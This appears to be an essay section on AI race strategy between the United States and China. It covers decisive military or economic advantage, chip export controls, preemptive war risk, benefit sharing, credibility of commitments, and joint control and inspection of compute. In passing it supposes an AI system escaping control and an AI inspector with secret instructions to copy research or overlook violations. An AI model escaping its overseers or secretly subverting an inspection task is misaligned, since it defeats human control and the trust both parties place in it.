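Timing is a better reason for concern than any single weapon. Fearon expects a threatened country to respond with countermeasures, but these can take years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class submarines, the first of which began construction in 2020 and should be finished in 2031. If AI were finding new ways to track submarines every few months, a navy that takes more than a decade to build one could not keep up. But some defences, such as decoys or disconnecting a command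 system from outside networks, are much quicker to prepare. The attacker would also have to build its drones and interceptors before it could use them.

Nobody can settle this argument by listing what a superintelligence could do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that human speculation about it might be like gorillas wondering how people could defeat them. Fearon admits that his argument would fail if an AI could control people's minds, though he considers this fanciful. But this uncertainty would also make it harder for the leading state to bargain. If American generals could not tell whether a first strike would work, they would have trouble convincing Chinese generals that it would.

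### How far ahead is far enough?

A rival might also be safe if it was only slightly behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI passing through a series of capability levels. AI at level 30 might be able to dominate a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. Reaching any particular level first would then matter much less than opening a wide gap. People who favour a race seem to assume instead that at some level AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone at the level below.

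A country either had an atomic bomb or did not, so the United States was the only nuclear power until the first Soviet test, however close Soviet scientists were. By contrast, a country with slightly worse AI than its rival could still use it to defend its networks, hide its submarines and design its own weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a wide gap would be hard to open, partly because followers can copy or steal the leader's models. On a five-level security scale, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would keep out a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Even reaching level four would take much longer than a few months.

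An intelligence explosion could still turn a small lead into a large one, if the gains did not soon shrink. If the lead is as short as America's has been, the military case for a decisive advantage seems to depend on such an explosion.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Economic growth might give a country a decisive advantage without force. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. Economies have recently grown at a roughly steady rate, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays the same.

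Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. The larger the economy became, the faster it would grow. He represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

in which Y0 is the economy's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times the size of the economy. If k is 0.001, an economy of 30 starts out growing by 3 per cent a year and an economy of 20 by 2 per cent.

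| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

The gap between the two economies widens slowly for the first 20 years. By year 30, the larger economy is growing by 30 per cent a year and the smaller one by 5 per cent. A few months after year 33, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output. That is impossible, so the equation can describe growth only until it reaches some limit.

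The equation treats each country in isolation. Davidson points out that countries that trade can grow together, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might pass that threshold by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

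No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to learn to build the lithography machines it now gets from the Netherlands. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade cutting output everywhere to a third. He thinks the strategy could still work, because a country with more than half of world output would still be ahead afterwards, and it would recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year. It might also avoid the loss by separating gradually, or by using the threat of a break to get a trade deal that left it free to outgrow the others.

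Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to other countries. Much of the value of AI would come from combining it with factories and workers, and most of those are outside the United States. He imagines American AI systems teaching workers in a German factory to make better robots. The robots, and the knowledge of how to make them, would then be in Germany. Washington could forbid American companies to sell such services abroad, but the companies would lose a great deal of revenue and perhaps lose their customers to Chinese competitors. A ban would also be odd for a country that values free trade and has democratic allies.

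The last objection is that a bloc's success would set a precedent for splitting the bloc itself. If 51 people out of 100 formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

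He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it had more than half of world output and made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to keep authoritarian countries behind.

Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much, as Davidson acknowledges. AI researchers are more open to the idea. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that asked what would happen after AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years. Economists know more about what usually slows growth, and AI researchers know more about what the systems may be able to do, so neither group's opinion settles the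 matter.

American predominance declined after 1945 as Western Europe and Japan recovered. Later, China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. The United States paid for some of Europe's recovery and let European governments discriminate against American exports. To avoid a similar decline, the leader in Davidson's scenario would have to refuse to sell things that other countries badly wanted to buy. If it did, a rival would get worse terms the longer it waited, whereas Stalin could reasonably expect his position to improve with time.

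A country can be outgrown without being ruined, though. By year 30 in the table, the smaller economy is two and a half times its original size. Its government could feed its people and pay its army more easily than before, whereas Britain in 1945 was running out of money to pay for imports. China's leaders would mind being outgrown mainly because of what a far richer rival might do to them. On Fearon's argument, even enormous growth would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power.

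### Dollars, supplies and chips

A leader can also threaten to withhold something its rival needs. In May 1945, days after Germany surrendered, Washington abruptly cut Lend-Lease shipments to the Soviet Union, then restored some of them. Stalin told an American envoy that if the cut was meant as pressure, it was a mistake. Washington ended the programme altogether soon after Japan surrendered, and within four months Britain, which had depended on the supplies, signed the American loan agreement. Losing the supplies forced a dependent ally to accept American terms but only made the main rival more resentful.

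Chips may become a more powerful tool than Lend-Lease was. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI chips could become the "currency of economic power", because AI agents running on them would do the work of skilled employees. A country short of chips would then be short of labour in every industry. At present, lacking Nvidia's best chips only makes a country's AI development slower and more expensive. That is a much narrower effect than lacking dollars had in 1945, when governments without them could not buy enough food or fuel.

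It is hard to say how much more slowly, because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to chips. So far, the controls seem to have mattered more than Aschenbrenner expected in 2024, when he wrote that Huawei's AI chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money and that China could probably get ample compute by spending a bit more. Huawei's output in 2026 will be a tiny fraction of Nvidia's, according to the forecast that Anthropic cites.

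The effect on Chinese models has been much smaller than the effect on Chinese chips, because labs have found ways around the shortage. The wider gap reported in November 2026, after Chinese companies lost access to rented chips, suggests that tighter controls could do more, but it is too recent to show a lasting change.

The controls have also given China a reason to find substitutes, and Chinese companies have taken a large share of their home market for AI chips from Nvidia. The controls are only partly responsible, since China wanted its own chip industry anyway, and Chinese companies may still not have enough chips despite their larger market share. Europe also learned to manage with fewer dollars after 1945, through the European Payments Union. But the United States wanted Europe to recover, so it lost less from this than it would if China no longer needed American chips.

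Another difference is that Washington lent Britain money in return for a promise, whereas it has mostly used chip controls to hold China back, without naming terms on which it would resume sales. If it did offer chips in exchange for a settlement, it would be selling China the means to catch up. Lending to Britain carried no such risk, because a richer Britain was not going to become America's chief rival.

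AI services would be easier to use as leverage than chips. A chip keeps working for years after it is sold, but an American company that keeps a model's weights to itself can cut off a customer's access immediately, so the customer has a continuing reason to keep its side of a bargain. But China has good models of its own and would lose little by refusing such a bargain. The threat of losing access would work better on countries that had built their economies around American AI, and those are more likely to be allies, as Britain was in 1945.

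### The rival's reason to act first

Each of these forms of pressure could provoke a rival instead of compelling it. If China expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage, it would have a reason to act first. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to become much stronger. The threat of denial can have the same effect, as it did on Japan in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil.

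*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a country can safely wait as long as it can still retaliate, and the prospect of a terrible war restrains both sides. In the race, the paper assumes that the follower loses everything if the leader succeeds, and shares in the disaster if the leader loses control of its AI. Since waiting doesn't make the follower safe, a follower that fears disaster has a reason to hurry.

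Secrecy would not solve this problem for the United States. Katzke and Futerman point out that if China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the United States will never have a decisive lead. If it can't, it has a stronger reason to attack. In one war game about a race to advanced AI, the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about how real governments would act, because the players did not risk losing real cities.

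Aschenbrenner's plan therefore has a timing problem, because the United States would make its best offer only after China had to decide whether to attack. An economic lead would give more warning than a military one. In Davidson's example, the smaller country has 20 years before the gap becomes very large. He sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force, but they would have plenty of time to consider it.

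Governments have often considered preventive attacks without carrying them out. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and had earlier decided against attacking the Soviet programme while America still had an atomic monopoly. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect similar restraint over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

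Some of the reasons a rival might not attack would also make it harder to compel. A Chinese government that thought superintelligence was science fiction would not attack American data centres, or make concessions to avoid being dominated by it. The same is true if Chinese leaders agree with Fearon that their nuclear deterrent will survive, because they could then let the United States win the race and still refuse its terms. To get an agreement, the United States would have to frighten China enough that it signs, but not so much that it attacks in desperation.

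Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips, would make this harder because China claims it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Cutting China off from Taiwan's chips might add to the risk, because China would then lose less if the fighting destroyed the factories.

China could also respond by making its nuclear forces quicker to fire. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear powers to be more likely to use AI in ways that could speed up escalation when they are less confident of their second-strike capability. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. If an American lead made China doubt its deterrent, Beijing might give machines a larger role in its nuclear decisions, which would make everyone less safe without making a settlement more likely.

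The Modern War Institute essay advises American officials to avoid sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons, because the claims could intensify a nuclear competition with two major rivals at once. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to achieve an "eternal 1991", which is the kind of statement that might alarm Beijing. But Aschenbrenner's plan would require American officials to persuade China that such weapons were coming, because otherwise China would have no reason to accept the deal.

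## Could an AI leader offer more than America could, and would the offer be believed?

An AI leader would need to offer its rivals benefits as well as threaten them, since a rival that gains nothing from a settlement has little reason to keep it. After the war, the United States offered Europe food, fuel and machinery, and Europeans could see the goods arrive. An AI leader could offer more, because some of what AI produces costs almost nothing to copy. But under Aschenbrenner's plan, China would also have to rely on an American promise to leave it alone once the United States was strong enough to do otherwise, and the United States could not deliver that future restraint in advance.

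### What Marshall aid cost the United States

The United States provided about $13.3 billion under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952, more than 90 per cent of it as grants. The George C. Marshall Foundation (2026) puts this at about 5 per cent of American output, and *The Spirit of the Marshall Plan*, from the German Marshall Fund, gives 5.2 per cent. Both figures seem to compare the whole programme with a single year's output. Spread over the years of the programme, the aid came to a little over 1 per cent of output a year. It took a larger share of the federal budget, with the 1949 appropriation accounting for roughly 12 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service.

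Goods sent to Europe, such as steel for a French railway, could not be used at home. Before Congress voted on the Marshall Plan, one Truman administration committee examined whether the country had enough physical resources to spare, and another studied how the extra exports would affect American production and prices. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) reports that opponents said the plan would cost every man, woman and child in the country $129, and that some called it "money down a rat hole".

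The amount of aid explains only part of what the Marshall Plan achieved. The United States gave Europe more per year between 1945 and 1947 than it did under the plan. Ritschl, in *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, reports that the plan's aid hardly ever exceeded 2.5 per cent of the recipients' national product, and that researchers now think it worked much more through its political conditions than through its size.

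The most important of those conditions concerned Germany. The countries Germany had occupied were owed large debts, wanted reparations, and feared a German revival. The United States linked its aid to freer trade within Europe, the rebuilding of West Germany, and a standstill on war debts and reparations as long as Germany stayed divided. Ritschl and Helge Berger interpret the plan as a commitment device, one that made European countries' promises to one another believable. France could tolerate a stronger Germany because American troops were staying in Europe.

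After 1945, the United States could guarantee other countries' promises because it was stronger than all of them and largely outside their quarrel. In a settlement with China, America's own promises would be in doubt, and there would be no stronger country to guarantee them.

### Results, access, chips and weights

Knowledge is easier to give away than steel. If an American AI system designs a drug, the United States can send the design to China and still use it at home. In 2022 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Other people can download them, and DeepMind can still use them.

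Running a model is more like supplying steel, because every answer takes time on chips that could be doing other work. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a software developer's moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month. That was about 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, but an offer to do research for a whole country would still use a great deal of compute.

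A leader could share four main things, apart from money.

| What it shares | Cost to the leader | Benefit to the recipient | Risk of diffusion | Can it withdraw the gift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results, such as a drug design | Almost nothing to copy | Large if the recipient can test and manufacture the drug | Low, though some results have military uses | No, but it can stop sending new ones |
| Access to models on its own servers | Compute for every request | Broad, since the recipient chooses the tasks | Moderate, because of distillation | Yes, at once |
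| Chips | High, since it can no longer use them | The recipient can train and run its own models, if it has the engineers and electricity | High | Not easily |
| Model weights | Little to copy, but it gives up exclusive use | Very large, if the recipient has chips to run the model | Complete | No |

The best gifts for the leader to give are results, such as finished drug designs, because they are cheap to share and reveal little about the model that produced them. Model weights are also cheap to copy, but sharing the best ones would give up much of the lead.

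Shared results would help some countries far more than others. ChatGDP, an economics blog, argues that much of the gain from AI will at first come through expensive machines, which poor countries cannot copy for free. In its example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, the employer would save $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. A free design for a better robot would therefore be worth little in Malawi.

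It would be worth much more in China, which has the factories, engineers and robots to use it. China would be unusually well placed both to benefit from American generosity and to turn the benefits into military or commercial strength.

Dennis and colleagues explain that sharing could make a race less intense, because a country that expects to receive some of the winner's gains has less to fear from losing and may invest less in competing. But they also cite models in which sharing technology intensifies competition by giving a country that had been too far behind to compete a chance of winning. This is a reason to share drugs or money rather than chips.

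The United States has not offered anything like this to China. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were not offered there. A 2024 State Department partnership pledged $100 million to help developing countries use AI, which is less than a thousandth of the value of Marshall aid in 2017 dollars. The United States does give China data on the positions of objects in space to prevent satellite collisions, which is a small precedent for sharing with a rival. But sharing this data costs little and also protects American satellites.

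Dennis and colleagues suggest that an extremely dominant United States might share some benefits with its competitors to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. They also expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most to national power. An American president might therefore struggle most to win support for an offer to China when the American lead was large enough to bargain with.

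### A gift the leader can take back

Marshall aid was partly revocable too. Congress voted the money a year at a time. American officials threatened to cut off aid to Italy for failing to adopt recommended programmes, and in April 1950 they withheld aid from Greece until its government changed its policies. After the Korean War began, they told the Europeans that a growing share of the aid would go to rearmament. But Washington could stop only future deliveries, so a French factory kept its American machinery even if Congress cut the aid the following year.

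If China instead used American models on American servers, the United States could cut off China's access at any time. This would help the United States enforce the terms. It could also offer more, because it would not have to trust China much.

China, however, would have to trust the United States more than Europe did. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries which plan around shared benefits and then lose them may be more vulnerable than before. A hospital system that had rebuilt its work around an American model would be in serious trouble if it lost access to the model, as would a government that had let its own AI laboratories shrink because it expected to use American ones.

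Suppose, on the same invented scale as before, that refusing a deal is worth 40 to China and a deal that lasts is worth 60. If the gifts are machines and the United States stops sending them after a year, China keeps the first year's machines and ends up at 45, so it gains by accepting even if it is sure the United States will cheat. If the gift is access, and China has run down its own laboratories, being cut off might leave it at 20. It should accept only if it thinks the United States is at least 50 per cent likely to keep its word.

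China could protect itself by keeping its laboratories at full strength, but then the United States would not have got China to stop racing. China could also ask for things the United States could not take back, such as published results or the weights of older models. The United States could hand over old weights fairly safely, but China would gain little from them because it is usually only months behind. They would be worth more to countries with no advanced models of their own.

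### Why a growing leader is hard to believe

China's larger worry would be how the United States might behave after the settlement had made it safer. The argument runs as follows:

1. The settlement requires the follower to give up something now, such as its largest training runs or its chance to sabotage the leader.
2. In return, the leader makes promises about the future. It will share benefits and will not use its superiority against the follower.
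3. At first the follower can punish a broken promise, for example by resuming the race.
4. The leader's advantage keeps growing, so the follower's ability to punish it shrinks.
5. The leader therefore has less and less reason to keep its promises. Both sides can see this before they sign.

In the table's example, the leader promises benefits worth 25 a year but delivers only as much as the follower could make it lose if it broke the promise. That loss shrinks each year for a growing leader and rises for a fading one.

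| Year | Growing leader's loss if it cheats | What the follower gets | Fading leader's loss if it cheats | What the follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| Every later year | 0 | 0 | 40 or more | 25 |

In both cases the follower gets 80 in the first five years. After that, the growing leader gives nothing, while the fading leader gives the full amount every year. This difference matters a great deal because a settlement is supposed to last.

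The example understates how far a fading leader can be trusted in the early years, when it could cheat without being punished. Such a leader wants rules that will protect it once it is weaker, and other states are unlikely to respect those rules later if it has ignored them. Postwar America, as Ikenberry describes it, was in this position. He writes that it tried to lock other states into institutions while leaving itself as free as possible, but that the institutions inevitably limited it too.

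The argument against trusting a growing leader has some weak points. The leader may not know that it will keep growing. Forethought is unsure how well a leading country could stop its technology from spreading, and a government with the same doubts would have some reason to settle early, as the United States did after 1945. The leader might also need the follower's help against dangers it could not remove alone, such as an AI system that escaped control in China.

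Other countries could also punish the leader. The United States needs chipmaking equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, and both might wonder how it would treat them if it broke its word to China. But this would protect China only as long as the United States needed those two countries.

Growth would also make gifts easier to afford. A gift worth 25 is 25% of the output of an economy of 100, but only 0.25% of an economy of 10,000. A very rich leader might keep giving simply because it would hardly notice the expense. So China might reasonably believe an American promise to share medicines.

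A promise of non-interference would be harder to believe than an offer of medicines, because the stronger the United States became, the more it could gain by breaking the promise, over Taiwan for example. If China's leaders care more about staying in power than about receiving medicines, they would have more reason to doubt the part of the offer they value most.

### Do democracies keep their promises?

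American conduct in 2025 and 2026 is a difficult test for Ikenberry's claim that open democracies make more credible commitments than other states.

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Both withdrawals took effect a year later. The United States had joined the Paris agreement in 2016, left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, so its policy had changed after each of the last three presidential elections. In 2025 Trump also imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico, despite the trade agreement he had signed with them in his first term.

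American use of force may worry Beijing more. US aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, after five rounds of talks between the two governments that spring. Nonzero, a newsletter, wrote in February 2026 that this attack and the invasion of Venezuela in January had violated the United Nations Charter, and that a third violation seemed to be coming as American forces gathered near Iran. It pointed out that China had not launched a military assault on a sovereign state since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. It argued more broadly that a country's democracy at home is a poor guide to how it would treat others if AI made it dominant.

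That comparison is too favorable to China, which has also ignored international rulings. In 2016 it rejected a tribunal's decision against its claims in the South China Sea. But China's own faults would not give its leaders a reason to trust the United States.

Ikenberry's claim is still partly right. The United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris agreement a year in advance. It would also have trouble hiding a large breach of an AI agreement from journalists, whistleblowers and opposition politicians. This openness helps other countries see whether the United States is keeping a promise, but it does not oblige the next president to keep it.

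Congress can make it harder for a president to leave an international agreement. A December 2023 law forbids a president to withdraw from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. An AI settlement with similar protection would be more credible than an understanding between two leaders.

Democracies also have a poor record on promises to share their wealth. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that target in 2023.

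Companies' promises can be just as fragile. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This fits the commitment problem, because the pledge would have been hardest to keep when competitors were close. But Anthropic had made the promise without anyone else promising to stop in return. It would lose less by pausing under a settlement that also stopped its competitors. The change also suggests that a lead can make restraint easier. A government that relied on such restraint would have to ask what would happen when the lead narrowed.

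OpenAI's early structure is a closer parallel to an offer to share benefits. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit. When Dennis and colleagues wrote in early 2025, it was planning to abandon this arrangement to attract investors, and it did so that October.

A proposal called the Windfall Clause is meant to avoid this problem. AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Most companies would expect the promise to cost them little because they would not expect to reach the threshold. It would become expensive only for a company that succeeded, so Dennis and colleagues suggest making it legally binding from the start. Even then, it would protect foreign recipients only if American courts enforced it and Congress did not interfere with it.

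### Paying in advance

The leader could make its promises more believable by delivering some of the benefits before the follower gave anything up. Medicines and money would show goodwill but would not help the follower punish a broken promise. Chips would, because the follower could use them to resume competing.

They would also require a large sacrifice from the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about five times as many advanced chips as China. If it gave China a fifth of its chips, it would have only twice as many as China. This would make the American promise much more credible, because the United States would have given up much of the advantage that had brought China to negotiate.

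The reassurance would also fade, because chips become outdated within a few years and China would then need another delivery or its own supply. The United States would again be able to break its promise, though China would have had those years to build up its industry.

Companies already sell chips, but transferring them as security for a settlement is only a proposal. China might also distrust the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. American lawmakers had been calling for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but China's government could hardly accept chips as security for a settlement if it feared that Washington could switch them off.

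Dennis and colleagues discuss another form of advance payment, in which an international fund would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. If China had a share of the fund, it would benefit automatically as American companies grew. But the companies would still be under American law. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so Beijing knows that rivals can block money held in their territory.

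The two sides could also exchange concessions in small steps, so that neither would lose much if the other cheated. The United States might send some chips, China might admit some inspectors, and each would wait before doing more. This would work best while both still had something to withhold. It would fail if one step, such as closing China's best laboratory, mattered more than all the others combined.

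### Sharing control of compute

The leader could put some of its chips under joint control instead of giving them away. Dennis and colleagues cite CERN, the European laboratory where countries pool their money for particle physics, as a model for a shared pool of compute. Similar programmes already exist in the United States and Britain, which give their researchers access to computing, and in the European Union, which has a joint supercomputing programme. However, none of these programmes gives a rival a veto over the most advanced AI systems.

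A more ambitious version would put all frontier development under one international body. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager call this an International Monopoly in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), and note that many scholars and policymakers preferred it for nuclear technology in the early atomic era. It would need less invasive monitoring than separate national programmes under an agreed limit, but countries might lose some sovereignty. They also find no clear case in which major powers restricted development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

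Joint control would address the commitment problem directly. If the best models ran only with both governments' permission, the United States could not use them to pull further ahead of China, and it could not cut China off by itself.

The data centres would still have to be somewhere, and if they were all in the United States or all in China, the host country's troops could quickly seize them. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading atomic plants among several countries for this reason. The two governments could split the compute between their territories, and each could be required to get the other's approval before starting a large training run. If the arrangement collapsed, each would keep the chips on its own soil, so the split would have to be one that both could accept even then.

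China would also have to worry about the design of the locks. American companies would probably supply many of the chips and much of the software, and a hidden flaw could let the United States run models without Chinese approval. American officials, in turn, would worry that Chinese engineers working inside the shared data centres might copy what they saw.

### Checking data centres and chips

Satellite pictures, electricity use, chip sales and spying can already reveal a large data centre, but they show little about what its chips are doing.

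Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would first work out whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The United States and China could each make their own checks instead of relying on a single international inspectorate. Banned research might leave little physical trace, so the treaty also relies on interviews and whistleblowers.

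The system is only a proposal. Dennis and colleagues describe two technical measures that might help. Cloud companies could classify their customers' work without necessarily reading all of it, and chipmakers could build controls into future chips, though these controls still need substantial research. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that some problems in verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution.

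Even perfect inspection would not make every promise believable. Inspectors can report that the United States is obeying the rules today, but China also needs to know what it could do if they reported a violation next year. If the American advantage had kept growing, China might be unable to respond.

Inspection would help more if the agreement stopped the leader from growing stronger. In the earlier table, the leader's loss from cheating fell from 40 to 0 because its advantage kept increasing. If inspectors confirmed that neither country was training more powerful models, that loss might stay near 40 and the promise of 25 a year would remain credible. China therefore has more reason to believe an offer that limits American power than a mere promise to use it kindly. Aschenbrenner's plan to preserve a large American lead makes a credible offer harder, especially if the United States keeps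 improving its own systems.

Each side might also distrust the inspection equipment. China might fear that equipment built by American engineers was also a way to spy, while American officials might fear that equipment built by Chinese engineers would miss Chinese violations. One remedy is to make many identical devices and let each side choose some at random to take apart. This makes tampering risky, but modern chips are so complicated that a laboratory might not find a well-hidden flaw. In April 2026, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published research on identifying the data that enter and leave an AI cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust.

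AI might also help carry out the inspections. An AI inspector could read a laboratory's code and records, report only whether it had found a violation, and then delete everything it had read, whereas a human inspector would remember the laboratory's secrets. This could make a government more willing to open its laboratories, but nobody has shown that such a system would be reliable enough for two rival powers to trust it with their security.

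The country with the best AI could probably build the best inspector, but its rival would distrust that inspector because of the country's lead in AI. China might suspect that an American inspector had secret instructions to copy Chinese research or overlook American violations. If China used a weaker system of its own, it would be at the same disadvantage as in checking a treaty's text, and the United States would have to let a Chinese AI read its laboratories' most valuable records.
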